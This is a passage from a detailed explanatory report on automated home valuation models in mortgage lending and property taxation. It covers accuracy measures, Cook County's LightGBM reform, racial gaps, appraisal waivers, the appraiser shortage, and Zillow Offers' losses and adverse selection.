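| Better neighborhood | *γ* | +0.09 |
| Stronger month | *δ* | +0.04 |
| Total | | 12.86 |

The exponential of 12.86 is about $384,600, so the contract price is 4% above the estimate. A new kitchen missing from public records could explain the difference, or a buyer who agreed to pay too much. Both are part of *ε*, and the model cannot separate them.

A repeat-sales model needs no list of features, because it compares two sales of the same home:

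ln *P*ₜ − ln *P*ₛ = *δ*ₜ − *δ*ₛ + *u*

The home sold first at date *s* and again at date *t*, *δ* is the local price level at each date, and *u* is the error. Fitting this equation to thousands of pairs of sales produces a local price index. If a home sold for $300,000 in 2019 and the index has risen 30% since, the estimate is $390,000.

Jiang and Zhang point out in *Collateral Value Uncertainty and Mortgage Credit Provision* that a repeat-sales model accounts for every feature of a home that stays the same, including those that no database records. The model goes wrong when the home has changed between sales. In *Fairness Drift*, a study of property assessments in Cook County, Illinois, Liu (2026) built a repeat-sales index for neighborhoods in and around Chicago. In the cheapest fifth of neighborhoods, 40% to 50% of the sale pairs were for homes renovated and resold. Liu had to exclude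 them because their price gains came more from the renovation than from the market.

Newer AVMs mostly use decision trees. A tree divides past sales into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the floor area is above 1,600 square feet, and predicts the average log price of the group a home falls into. Gradient boosting builds many small trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors left by the earlier trees, and adds up their predictions. The estimated value of a bathroom can then be higher in one neighborhood than in another without anyone specifying this in advance. Cook County uses gradient boosting software called LightGBM to value homes for property tax. The property website Zillow uses a neural network.

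Training data can matter more than method. Bergadano and colleagues wanted a tool for appraisal companies, so they trained their model on 3,983 professional appraisals in Turin. A model like that learns appraisers' habits along with local prices, so it would be a poor independent check on appraisers. Fannie Mae's waiver system has a milder version of this problem, since it searches for an earlier appraisal of the same home.

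### What the accuracy figures mean

Suppose a model values five homes that then sell, and its errors are −12%, −4%, +1%, +6% and +15% of the sale prices. Ignoring the signs, the errors in order are 1%, 4%, 6%, 12% and 15%, so the median absolute percentage error is 6%. Three of the five estimates, or 60%, are within 10% of the sale price. Clear Capital's *AVM Testing*, a vendor's glossary, abbreviates this share to P10. The average error with the signs kept is +1.2%, which is the model's bias, or its overall tendency to be too high or too low.

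If the model had produced no value for a sixth home because it lacked data, its coverage would be five homes in six. A vendor can improve the other figures by not valuing difficult homes, so an error rate means little without the coverage figure.

A lender needs to know how far to trust the estimate for a particular home, so many AVMs also report a forecast standard deviation (FSD), which estimates how widely the errors spread for homes like that one. If the FSD is 10% and errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on zero, about 68% of such estimates will be within 10% of the price, 16% will be more than 10% too low and 16% will be more than 10% too high. When an estimate is just over 11% too high, a loan at 90% LTV is larger than the home is worth.

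Vendors often convert the FSD into a confidence score, which can sound more reassuring than it should. *Automated Valuation Models*, a sales document from the mortgage-data company ICE, pairs FSDs of 1 to 50 for one model with confidence scores of 99 to 50. Those endpoints fit a score of 100 minus the FSD. If that is the formula, a confidence score of 90 means an FSD of 10, which carries the one-in-six chance just described.

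A normal distribution estimates the number of moderate valuation errors reasonably well, but it understates the number of large ones, which cost lenders most. Zillow's published median error for its AVM, the Zestimate, was 7.01% in July 2025 for homes that were not for sale. A normal distribution with that median error has a standard deviation of 10.4% and would put 5% of estimates more than 20% away from the price. The actual share was 16.8%. If half of those errors were overvaluations, the Zestimate overvalued about one home in 12 by more than 20%, compared with one in 37 under the normal distribution. On the same assumption, it overvalued 18.6% of homes by more than 10%, close to the normal distribution's 16.8%.

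### Estimates that include the asking price

Zillow's figures for homes on the market look far better than its figures for other homes.

| Zestimate accuracy, July 28, 2025 | Homes on the market | Homes off the market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median error | 1.83% | 7.01% |
| Within 5% of the sale price | 83.95% | 38.69% |
| Within 10% | 95.39% | 62.71% |
| Within 20% | 98.83% | 83.20% |
| Homes with an estimate | 1.9 million | 116.3 million |

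The gap has widened slightly since. *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?* (Firks, 2026), an estate agent's guide for sellers, gives Zillow's figures of August 8, 2026 as 1.78% and 7.20%. For homes on the market, Zillow compares the sale price with its last estimate before the sale went pending, and by then the asking price is one of the model's inputs. Redfin, a rival website, advertises a median error of 1.96%, also for homes on the market.

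Suppose a model values a home at $360,000, and the owner lists it for $405,000. If the model gives the asking price 80% of the weight, its new estimate is $396,000. If the home sells for $400,000, the new estimate is off by 1% instead of 10%. But if the home is really worth $350,000, the first estimate was nearly right and would have shown that the price was too high, while the new one supports the inflated price.

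Appraisers have much the same problem when they read the contract before valuing the home. An asking price is still evidence, because the agent who suggested it has usually walked through the house, and a listing also adds newer facts about the property. Using the asking price probably improves the estimate but makes it less useful as a check, because the estimate and the price it is compared with now both reflect the seller's opinion.

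State figures suggest that listing data improves automated valuations most where they are otherwise least accurate. For off-market homes, the median error was 12.03% in Vermont and 4.54% in Nevada, a difference of 7.5 percentage points. For homes on the market, it was 2.43% in Vermont and 1.26% in Nevada, a difference of 1.2 points.

AVM vendors know about this problem. HouseCanary's *Why Prelist Benchmarks Matter More for AVM Accuracy* calls it "snap-to-list price" bias and recommends testing models on estimates made before a home is listed. Clear Capital's *A Lender’s Guide to the Top 3 AVM Testing Methods* describes another test that compares the model with refinance appraisals. Those homes are usually not for sale, so the model has no asking price to copy, but the benchmark is an appraiser's opinion instead of a market price. The earlier study of Fannie Mae refinances found such appraisals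 more than 5% too high on average, so a model that also overvalues homes could pass the test.

The off-market error is the relevant one for refinances, where lenders use waivers most. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac don't use Zillow's model, and the industry distinguishes "lending-grade" AVMs from the "marketing-grade" ones on property websites. Brookings (2023) found too little public information to confirm that lending-grade models are better. Federal standards now require quality controls for the AVMs that lenders use.

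Even so, Zillow's off-market estimates compare well with the valuations of appraisers who did not have the contract. In Eriksen and colleagues' study of foreclosed homes, those appraisers came within 10% of the contract price 60.6% of the time, while Zillow's off-market estimates came within 10% of the sale price 62.7% of the time. The samples are very different, and foreclosed homes are harder to value, so this comparison cannot show which is more accurate. But it suggests that a model without the asking price and an appraiser without the contract price make errors of roughly similar size, and that both appear far more accurate when given those prices.

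Sale prices are also an imperfect standard. Jiang and Zhang explain that few people are looking for any particular house at a given moment, so its price depends partly on whether an eager buyer is among them. Suppose this luck has a standard deviation of 6%, and a model's measured errors have a standard deviation of 10%. If the luck is independent of the model's own error, that error has a standard deviation of √(10² − 6²), or 8%. Even a perfect model would appear to be wrong by about 6%, so a model with a measured error of 2% must be getting some information about that luck from the listing.

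### Which homes the models get most wrong

A model gives the same value to two homes that look the same in the records. Suppose it values both at $400,000, but one is in excellent condition and sells for $440,000, while the other has a failing roof and sells for $360,000. The model has undervalued the first by 9% and overvalued the second by 11%. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, describe the same effect in property-tax assessments. Assessors have less information than buyers, who can tour a home and hire an inspector, so assessed values drift toward the local average. As a result, assessors on average overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones.

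Overvaluing cheaper homes is the more dangerous error for a mortgage lender. These are also the homes where a visit would help most, because they are often cheap due to their poor condition.

Zillow's *The Zestimate Explained* acknowledges that errors are larger where sales are few or homes are unusual. For off-market homes, Zillow's July 2025 figures show the highest median errors in Vermont, Maine and West Virginia, all largely rural, at 10% to 12%. In Vermont, almost a third of estimates differed from the sale price by more than 20%. Errors can also be large in cities. The median error was 11.37% in Pittsburgh, which has many old and varied houses, and 4.27% in Las Vegas, where large developments of similar houses are common.

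Rural homes are also difficult for appraisers. In the FHFA working paper *Appraisal Accuracy and Automated Valuation Models in Rural Areas*, Bogin and Shui (2018) found that appraisers valued about 25% of rural properties more than 5% above the contract price, compared with 12.7% of urban ones. Part of the difference may come from ordinary uncertainty. If rural estimates vary more and appraisers rarely report a value below the contract price, the extra variation will appear almost entirely as high appraisals. Bogin and Shui tested whether several AVMs, including two tree-based ones, could be a less biased alternative in rural areas, using sales the models had not been trained on. Any AVM used there has the same shortage of comparable sales as the appraiser.

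Jiang and Zhang used sales from 2000 to 2020 to measure which homes across the country are hard to price. They fitted a hedonic model, then fitted a second model to predict its squared errors from the homes' characteristics. Errors were larger for older homes and for homes much bigger or smaller than others nearby. The pattern in each zip code persisted for years, so it seems to come more from the local houses than from the state of the market.

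These homes are harder to borrow against. In a zip code where price uncertainty was one standard deviation higher, lenders were 25% more likely to reject a mortgage application because of the property, and the share of the price that buyers borrowed was about half a percentage point lower. To check whether riskier borrowers were the cause, Jiang and Zhang predicted each home's uncertainty from how unusual it was for its area. Buyers of the more unusual homes had similar credit scores and incomes to other buyers and did not default more often.

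Jiang and Zhang also used a model of the mortgage market to estimate what would happen if appraisers were replaced by software without their upward bias. Low valuations would become more common, rejections would rise by about 10 percentage points, and the average loan would shrink by about 2% of the price. This prediction applies only when the software's valuation replaces the appraiser's. When the appraisal is waived, the software's valuation doesn't take its place, so buyers avoid those rejections and lenders lose the warning of a low valuation.

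### Cook County's model in a moving market

Mortgage companies keep their models private, but Cook County's assessor has published code and data since 2019. Liu used the county's records to study what happened when a new AVM replaced an older process that relied heavily on human judgment.

Property-tax models differ from mortgage models in ways that limit the comparison. An assessor values every home as of one date and may leave the value in place for years, while a mortgage model makes a new estimate for each application. The assessor also has no contract price to check. An owner whose home is assessed too high pays more tax, which gives the owner a reason to object that nobody at a mortgage closing has. Owners of about 13% of Cook County's homes appealed each year from 2021 to 2024, and about half of them got a reduction.

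Until 2018 the county used a separate linear regression for each township, and staff then adjusted individual values by hand without keeping proper records. The new system used LightGBM, more detailed location data and a documented review. Because the county revalues a third of its territory each year, it introduced the system in Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. Liu could therefore compare areas that had received the system with those that had not yet.

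For each sale, Liu took the logarithm of the ratio of assessed value to sale price and measured how it changed with the price. In Chicago in 2020 the slope was −0.43, so a home that sold for 10% more than another had a ratio about 4% lower. After the reform, the slope flattened by 0.216, which removed about half of the relative overvaluation of cheaper homes. The average absolute error fell from 40% to 28%. The statistical evidence is limited because the 176,567 sales come from only three regions, but the change appeared immediately and lasted for the two years that Liu followed it.

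The next table gives the average absolute error of new assessments, in percent, with neighborhoods grouped by typical sale price within each region. These averages are not comparable with Zillow's medians, because extreme errors affect averages more.

| Assessment | Cheapest fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Most expensive fifth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chicago 2018, old system | 86.1 | 46.7 | 22.1 | 20.6 | 16.3 |
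| Chicago 2021, new model | 43.9 | 36.2 | 23.2 | 19.2 | 15.5 |
| North 2022, new model | 16.8 | 14.7 | 15.6 | 15.5 | 18.0 |
| South 2020, transitional system | 42.4 | 28.5 | 23.2 | 19.7 | 18.5 |
| South 2023, new model | 41.7 | 26.2 | 21.0 | 17.4 | 17.5 |

Almost all of Chicago's improvement came from its cheaper neighborhoods, where the old system had been very inaccurate. In the most expensive neighborhoods, the model did little better than the regressions and manual adjustments it replaced. Even after the reform, errors in the cheapest neighborhoods were nearly three times as large as in the most expensive ones.

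Some of the slope would exist even with perfect assessments. If two identical homes worth $400,000 sell for $380,000 and $420,000 by chance, an assessment of $400,000 looks about 5% too high for the first and about 5% too low for the second. But chance presumably affected sale prices both before and after the reform, so it cannot easily explain why the slope halved.

In the southern suburbs, the new model did not measurably improve the slope, and the average error stayed at 26.7%. Accuracy improved slightly within each group of neighborhoods, but the cheapest group's share of sales rose from 21% to 28%, and its larger errors canceled the gain. Price growth in the cheapest neighborhoods also slowed. Based on repeat sales, prices there rose 24% in 2021, 19% in 2022 and only 4% in 2023, when prices in the most expensive neighborhoods rose 6%.

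The new assessments roughly matched the price level each neighborhood had reached, but they were too high where prices had been rising fastest. A neighborhood whose prices had grown 10 percentage points a year faster than another's received values about 3.4% higher relative to its sale prices. In Chicago in 2021, by contrast, rapid growth continued, so the same model undervalued the fastest-growing neighborhoods. A change in the market also caused large losses at Zillow's home-buying business, whose model had predicted that prices would keep rising when in fact they stopped.

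A mortgage AVM can reduce this problem by updating often. In the northern suburbs, the old values had an average error of 30.5% on 2022 sales, compared with 15.9% for the new ones. Frequent updates do not remove the problem, because closed sales always reflect a market at least a few weeks old.

Liu then tested whether a flexible model loses more accuracy than a simple one when a trend ends. The fitted production model is not public, so Liu built a hedonic model and a LightGBM model from the assessor's archived data for the southern suburbs. Liu trained both on three years of earlier sales, with the same 20 or so inputs, and tested them on homes left out of the training data.

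| Test year | Price trend | Hedonic error | LightGBM error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | Continued | 29.1% | 28.0% |
| 2020 | Continued | 27.3% | 27.6% |
| 2021 | Continued | 25.0% | 24.8% |
| 2022 | Continued | 25.8% | 25.5% |
| 2023 | Broke | 25.9% | 26.6% |

The flexible model gained at most about one percentage point while the trend continued, and lost 0.7 points when the trend ended. The 2023 difference is statistically the clearest of the five, but it comes from one year in one area. That year's test also used a different data archive and valued every home as of January 1. When Liu had the models predict the price on each home's actual sale date, they performed about equally well. The learning method made little difference in any year, which may be the more useful finding. Chicago's 12-point improvement probably came more from better location data and better procedures than from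 LightGBM itself, although Liu cannot separate their effects.

A model's training goal can also matter. Software normally looks for the smallest average squared error and has no reason to care whether the errors fall mainly on cheap homes. Acevedo Villena, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Property Tax*, working with Cook County's assessor, added a penalty that grows when log errors move together with log prices:

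average of *eᵢ*² + *λ* × Cov(*e*, ln *P*)²

Here *eᵢ* is the log of the ratio of estimated value to sale price for home *i*, Cov is the covariance, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. A closely related version gives extra weight to errors on very cheap and very expensive homes. On sales from 2025, it reduced a standard measure of the overvaluation of cheap homes by 39% and raised the log-price error by 1.7%. *R*², the share of the variation in dollar prices that the model explains, barely changed, from 0.904 to 0.908. Expensive homes dominate a measure in dollars, so a model can explain 90% of the variation in prices and still have a large, systematic error on cheap homes.

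### Racial gaps under appraisers and models

One argument for AVMs is that they estimate a home's value without anyone meeting the owner. Freddie Mac's researchers reported in 2021 that 12.5% of purchase appraisals in mostly Black census tracts were below the contract price, compared with 7.4% in mostly white tracts. Researchers at AEI dispute that such gaps show racial bias and attribute them largely to economic differences. In 2022 Fannie Mae's researchers compared refinance appraisals with a model's estimates and found only a small average difference between Black and white owners, but appraisers more often overvalued white-owned homes in mostly Black neighborhoods. However, the Urban Institute, a research organization in Washington, found in 2020 that AVM errors were also larger as a percentage of the price in mostly Black neighborhoods.

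Price uncertainty could explain part of the gap for both appraisers and models. Jiang and Zhang found that home prices are harder to predict in low-income and mostly Black zip codes. If appraisals averaged 5% above the contract price in two neighborhoods, with a standard deviation of 4% in one and 6% in the other, about 11% would fall below the contract price in the first and 20% in the second, even if every appraiser treated everyone alike. Differences in uncertainty between neighborhoods would not explain the gap between white and Black owners within the same neighborhoods, but bias or renovations missing from the model's data could.

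Removing the appraiser would therefore eliminate one possible source of bias, but the uncertainty would remain. Liu cites a similar finding by Blattner and Nelson (2021), who traced disparities in credit scores to poorer data on minority and low-income borrowers rather than to the scoring model.

The choice of measure can reverse the direction of a gap. In Chicago in 2018 and 2019, assessments were higher relative to sale prices in neighborhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents. Liu reports that Avenancio-León and Howard (2022) likewise found that Black and Hispanic owners face higher assessments relative to market value than white owners in the same jurisdiction. But among homes of the same price, the 2020 assessment-to-price ratios were about a third lower in an all-minority neighborhood than in an all-white one. The old system overvalued cheap homes, which were more common in minority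 neighborhoods, while its coarse neighborhood averages pulled down the values of more expensive homes there.

The new model narrowed the racial gap among homes of the same price by roughly a third, but the estimate is imprecise. The gap also narrowed, by somewhat less, after reassessments in the suburbs, including the 2020 reassessment of the southern suburbs, which took place before the new model was used there. The evidence that the model reduced racial gaps is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it reduced the overvaluation of cheap homes.

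Better data can make valuations both more accurate and fairer. Smith and colleagues studied 26 million sales in 95% of US counties and simulated assessment models with different sets of inputs. When extra property features made a model more accurate, they also made it fairer to owners of cheaper homes more than 99% of the time. Public Census data about neighborhoods would improve on current assessments in hundreds of counties and reduce disparities by neighborhood race and income. But some of those data, such as residents' marital status and the share of households receiving food assistance, would be awkward for a mortgage lender to use. Federal law prohibits lenders from discriminating against applicants because they are unmarried or receive public assistance.

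## Which errors pass when a model is the only check?

An overvalued home gets too large a mortgage only if every check on the loan misses the problem. How many of these loans get through depends on how accurate each check is, whether the checks make the same mistakes, and what happens after one of them flags a loan.

### Counting the misses

Suppose buyers agree to pay $400,000 each for 1,000 homes, of which 950 are worth the price and 50 are worth only $350,000. A model's errors follow a normal distribution centered on zero with a standard deviation of 10%. The lender flags a home when the model's estimate is below $360,000, which is 10% less than the contract price. This rule flags about 16% of the sound homes and about 60% of the overvalued ones.

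The model alone therefore catches 30 of the 50 overvalued homes and misses 20. It also flags 152 homes that are not overvalued, so only about one in six flags is correct.

If an appraiser who is as accurate as the model and does not know the contract price also checked the homes, and the appraiser's errors were independent of the model's, the appraiser would catch 12 of the 20 homes that the model missed, leaving 8. The appraiser would also flag another 128 sound homes.

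An appraiser who always repeats the contract price adds nothing, but most real appraisers do slightly better. In the study of foreclosed homes, appraisers who knew the price gave about 87% fewer low values. At that rate, the appraiser catches about 2 of the 20 missed homes and flags 17 additional sound ones.

| Checks on the loan | Overvalued homes missed, of 50 | Sound homes flagged, of 950 |
| --- | --- | --- |
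| Model alone | 20 | 152 |
| Model and independent appraiser | 8 | 280 |
| Model and appraiser who usually confirms the price | 18 | 169 |
| Model and appraiser who always repeats the price | 20 | 152 |

Two checks can share errors for other reasons too. A model and an appraiser may both rely on the same overpriced sale next door, or on the same wrong floor area. If each check misses a share *m* of the overvalued homes, the share that both miss is

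*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two checks' misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With *m* at 0.4, both checks miss 8 homes when *ρ* is 0, 14 when it is 0.5 and 20 when it is 1. If the false alarms are equally correlated, their number falls from 280 to 216 to 152. So a second check that adds few false alarms may mostly be repeating the first.

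Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac connect the checks differently. If the model accepts the value, no appraiser reviews it. Otherwise the lender orders an appraisal, and an appraised value that matches the price is normally accepted. This process catches an overvalued home only if the model and the appraiser both flag it.

| Type of appraiser | Appraisal on every loan | Appraisal only if the model flags the home |
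| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 30 caught, 152 false alarms | 18 caught, 24 false alarms |
| Usually confirms the price | 4 caught, 20 false alarms | 2 caught, 3 false alarms |

If appraisers were independent, waivers would let through 12 more overvalued homes per 1,000 purchases. With appraisers who usually confirm the price, the difference is about 2, because they catch so few overvalued homes. The process is weakest after the model flags 30 overvalued homes, when the appraiser, who has read the contract, clears 28 of them.

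The example probably understates how many problems appraisers catch. In the study of 6.5 million appraisals, appraised values below the contract price were about four times as common when Fannie Mae's model estimate was also below that price as when it was above. The example's assumptions produce a much smaller difference. Appraisers seem to report more of the problems that the model has also detected. Fannie Mae's Collateral Underwriter, which grades each new appraisal, may catch a few more. The true share of overvalued homes is also unknown, and the example uses 50 in 1,000 only for convenience.

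False alarms have different consequences at the two stages. If the model wrongly flags a home, the borrower pays for an appraisal and waits a week or so, whereas the buyer may lose the house if an appraiser wrongly reports a low value.

### What a visit can reveal

An AVM can be accurate on average and still have no data on a hole in the roof. Fannie Mae tries to limit this risk with rules. Lyle Radke, its principal of collateral risk, told Peck that the company offers no waiver if a home was in poor condition when an appraiser last saw it. Severe weather or a natural disaster since then can also rule out a waiver or lead the company to ask for more data. These rules should detect long-standing neglect and public disasters, but not a burst pipe or a renovation that stopped when the owner ran out of money.

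The table compares what each approach could plausibly find, judging by the data it uses.

| Problem | Records alone | Property data collection | Appraiser's visit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Storm damage | Sometimes, from disaster data | Yes | Yes |
| Leak or unfinished work | Rarely | Usually | Usually |
| Wrong floor area | Only if records conflict | Yes, if measured well | Yes, if measured well |
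| Neglected house next door | Only after it affects nearby sales | Perhaps, in photographs | Yes, with an effect on value |

Some evidence that buyers respond to things missing from the records comes from iBuyers, companies such as Opendoor and Offerpad that use AVMs to make cash offers for homes within hours. In *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020) found that recorded features, location and date explained more than 80% of price variation in sales involving an iBuyer, compared with 68% in other sales. They infer that ordinary buyers use information an algorithm lacks, such as the view, the quality of a nearby park or a badly kept house next door. Part of the gap may also arise because iBuyers choose standard homes, whose prices any model explains better.

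Wrong floor areas are common. *The Architecture of Trust* (Teikari, Jarrell and colleagues, 2025) cites the repeat-appraisal research by Eriksen and colleagues, in which two appraisers of the same home differed by more than 100 square feet in 25% of cases. With the coefficient in the earlier hedonic example, 100 square feet changes the estimate by 5%, or $20,000 on a $400,000 home. A model that takes the floor area from one old appraisal will repeat any error in that figure.

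The same figure also weakens the case for visits, since a second appraiser may measure no better than the first. Teikari and colleagues report that the two appraisers agreed on a home's condition only 32.3% of the time, well below the 55.9% in the 2016 version of the study, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. They also cite an industry estimate that about 30% of listings contain materially wrong information, but the estimate is too vague to be much use.

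There don't seem to be good counts of how often an appraiser's visit changes a lending decision. When Fannie Mae's model supports the contract price, appraisers report a value below it in about 3 cases in 100, and only some of those result from something they saw at the house. Appraisers might report low values more often if they did not know the contract price.

### What property data collection restores

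Property data collection brings back the in-person visit to the house. Radke told Peck that Fannie Mae requires data collectors to be trained and vetted, have no relationship with the transaction, pass a background check every year and use technology to record the property. Few appraisers have to pass an annual background check. The software can also confirm that the collector was at the right address.

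Sexton (2026), in *How tech is helping appraisals keep pace with a shrinking workforce*, describes similar visits for hybrid appraisals. Tanya Wright of Class Valuation, which sells these appraisals, says its collectors scan the whole house and use AI to make sure the video and photographs include every room.

These visits replace old facts with current ones, which deals with most of the problems in the table. Data collectors may even report the facts more honestly than appraisers do, because they don't have to justify a value. When the contract price looked high, some appraisers described comparable homes as smaller or plainer than they were.

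But the collector does not choose comparable sales or consider whether buyers are avoiding the street. A photograph may show the boarded-up house next door, but when the appraisal is waived, nobody is responsible for deciding how much that house lowers the price, so the model's estimate still has to account for it. The option is also still rare.

Peck reports that some people in the industry expect homeowners to scan their own homes eventually, which would make licensing data collectors unnecessary. Radke responded that the technology was not quite ready. If owners do start scanning their own homes, the check will lose much of its independence, because an owner who wants a larger refinance loan has a reason to leave any damp out of the scan.

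### What the model needs from past appraisers

Radke said that Fannie Mae offers a waiver only if it has an earlier appraisal of the home on file. It also considers the age of that appraisal and the model's confidence. The most common reason for refusing a waiver is that the system cannot validate the value, often because the home is unusual or the local sales data are hard to interpret. Radke called appraisers "the backbone of our collateral risk management program". About 70 million appraisals had passed through the shared portal by the interview in late 2024, up from 29 million in 2018.

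This dependence is clearest at Fannie Mae. Freddie Mac's system relies more directly on an AVM, so it may not need a recent appraisal of the same home.

The owner of a home that an appraiser visited in 2021 could refinance with a waiver in 2024, then sell in 2026 to a buyer who also gets a waiver. Unless someone had updated the record, Fannie Mae's system would still be using the floor area and condition from 2021. In 2018 the Inspector General described a six-year limit on the age of the earlier appraisal. If that limit still applies, the record expires in 2027 and the next loan needs an appraiser. The limit also means that Fannie Mae cannot waive every appraisal for long, because its records would expire.

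The stock of usable appraisals will still shrink. If the two companies buy the same number of loans each year and 28% of those loans have no appraisal, as in March 2026, after six years the portal will hold 28% fewer recent appraisals than it would have without waivers. The number of homes with a recent appraisal should fall by less, because some of the missing appraisals would have been repeats on the same home. New appraisals would also come increasingly from homes that are hard for the model to value, leaving fewer recent ones for ordinary homes.

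Waivers harm price data less than data on condition, because a purchase with a waiver still adds a sale price to the records, though a refinance with a waiver does not. That sale price may be wrong. If one of five comparable homes sold for $400,000 but was worth $350,000, and the other four sold for what they were worth, the five together overstate local values by about 3%. An appraiser who confirmed the price would have let in the same error, so waivers add errors only when a low appraisal would have reduced the price or ended the sale.

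These effects follow from how the system works, but nobody seems to have measured them, and no study has shown that waivers have made the models less accurate. Other changes work in the opposite direction. The new appraisal format collects more data from each visit, and property data collection updates the records of some homes that appraisers no longer see.

Mark Calabria, who ran the FHFA when it expanded waivers during the pandemic, told Peck that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac saw appraisals as friction and believed big data could replace them. Radke's description of the system suggests big data could replace appraisals only partly, unless the companies find another source of current facts about ordinary homes.

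### Fewer appraisers to call on

The companies could withdraw waivers overnight, but training appraisers would take longer. *Appraisal changes raise key questions for brokers, NAMB president says* (Sexton, 2026) reports that Michael Farrell, president of the National Association of Mortgage Brokers, put the average age of field appraisers at over 62. Farrell also said that about a quarter of them will leave rather than adopt the new reporting format, a forecast he attributes to the Appraisal Institute and the Appraisal Foundation. The average age is uncertain too, since Teikari and colleagues, relying on a 2023 source, say only that it is above 50. Wright has heard appraisers say they will retire instead of learning the new format, but she describes this as anecdotal.

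The format, Uniform Appraisal Dataset (UAD) 3.6, replaces several older forms with structured data that software can read. It became mandatory on November 2, 2026, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac let lenders that were not ready apply for a one-time exception to submit the old format through May 19, 2027. Farrell said an appraisal management company had recently quoted him $555 for a report in the old format and $850 for one in the new format, because too few appraisers were ready for the new one. He expected typical differences of $200 to $300 and delays of three to five days.

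A waiver avoids both the fee and the delay. McNamara names two lenders, AnnieMac and Lower, that are relying on waivers and in-house teams for this reason. The companies' systems decide which loans are offered a waiver, but lenders can accept more of the offers they receive. Appraisers then get less work, which could lead more of them to leave and make the next delay worse.

There is some evidence for each step of this cycle, but not for the cycle as a whole. Waivers did not start the decline, since the number of appraisers was already falling in the decade before 2017, when waivers were rare.

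The loss would matter most if the companies suddenly ended waivers. Because 28% of loans go without an appraisal, this would require 39% more appraisals on the two companies' loans. If a quarter of appraisers had left by then, each remaining appraiser would have to do about 85% more of this work. That is a high estimate, because the companies would be most likely to end waivers in a downturn, when fewer people borrow.

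Hybrid appraisals could ease the shortage. Wright estimates that a traditional appraiser spends about an hour driving to a home and another hour photographing and measuring it, and can manage only four or five homes a day. If someone else makes the visit, the appraiser can spend that time on the valuation.

### Zillow Offers

The best-known failure of automated home valuation happened outside mortgage lending. Zillow launched Zillow Offers in 2018 to buy homes directly from their owners, make repairs and resell them. It shut the business in November 2021 after heavy losses.

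Investors sued, and their *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022) describes how Zillow originally set a price. Human pricing experts adjusted the Zestimate, Zillow's AVM, and other models predicted how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in that time. Zillow used the results to make an initial offer. If the owner was interested, Zillow sent a team to inspect the home and subtracted the cost of repairs to reach a final offer. Zillow aimed to make or lose no more than about 2% on each home and to earn its money from fees, which left little room for error.

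In February 2021 Zillow began using the Zestimate itself as the initial offer in some markets, which removed the pricing expert from that step. The investors suing Zillow allege that it was still buying too few homes, partly because its models had underestimated how fast prices were rising. They allege that managers then started a program called Project Ketchup, which added a percentage to the offers that the algorithm and pricing analysts had produced. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), an order from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, puts the alleged increase at an average of 4% to 8% across all markets between about June and August 2021. The same court's later order, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), describes increases of up to 7% and says that purchases more than doubled in a quarter.

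Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million that quarter and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next (Zillow Group, 2021). The segment that included Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter. Losses on the homes in the final quarter were lower than expected, but the segment's adjusted loss for the full year, which excludes interest, tax and some other costs, was $650 million (Zillow Group, February 2022).

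Zillow blamed its inability to forecast prices, and chief executive Rich Barton said the unpredictability "far exceeds what we anticipated". If the lawsuit's allegations are true, however, the main problem may have been that managers with a purchase target overrode both the model and the staff who checked it. Fortune (2021) reported that Zillow expected to lose 5% to 7% on the roughly 18,000 homes it owned or had agreed to buy, about the size of the alleged increases. Some increase was reasonable if the models really had fallen behind the market, so the overpayment was probably smaller than the increases.

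Bishop (2026) reported in *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit* that Zillow agreed in October 2026 to pay investors $212.5 million, subject to court approval. The settlement does not establish that the allegations are true, and no trial has resolved the question. People may also have caused much of the loss by changing the model's output, which makes the case weaker evidence against AVMs.

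### Why sellers accept the offers that are too high

Even without the alleged increases, Zillow could overpay for the homes it bought while its estimates were accurate on average. An owner who knows what a home is worth will reject an offer that is too low and accept one that is too high. The five estimates in the earlier example had errors of −12%, −4%, +1%, +6% and +15%, which average only +1.2%. If the company offered the estimated amounts, the last three owners would accept, and it would overpay them by an average of 7.3%.

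Owners are more likely to accept offers that are too high, a problem economists call adverse selection. Owners will usually accept less for a quick sale, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. Buchak and colleagues found that iBuyers paid about 3.6% less than other buyers for similar homes, or roughly $9,000. Suppose a company's offers have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10%, and every owner knows the home's value and accepts up to 3.6% less. About 64% of owners accept, and the company pays them an average of 5.8% more than their homes are worth. If it cuts every offer by five percentage points, acceptances fall to 44%, but it still overpays by an average of 3.9%, because it overvalued the homes of the remaining sellers by more on average.

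Real owners know less than this, and some are in a hurry. Still, iBuyers behave as if adverse selection is a serious risk. Buchak and colleagues found that iBuyers bought none of the quarter of homes that were hardest for a hedonic model to price, even in cities where they were active. Among the homes they did buy, they earned their lowest returns on the ones that were harder to price. In the paper's simulation, an iBuyer's share of sales falls from about 5% to just above 1% if it cannot judge a home's quality beyond its recorded features. In an article for Columbia Business School, a co-author writes that a valuation error just above 5% can be enough to attract sellers with problem homes.

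More careful valuation takes time, so it is not an easy solution. In the same simulation, a buyer with perfect information but a slow process would make almost no purchases, because owners are paying for a fast sale. In a market where homes sell quickly anyway, which describes 2021 fairly well, owners of good homes have little reason to accept a discount, and the owners who still do are more likely to have bad ones.

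Zillow had tested its offers, but the test could miss this problem because it covered homes that Zillow did not buy. Its chief analytics officer said in February 2021 that when owners declined an offer, their homes later sold for within 1% of it. In the five-home example, the declined offers were 8% too low on average, and checking them would not reveal the overpayment on the other three homes.

### How lending differs from buying

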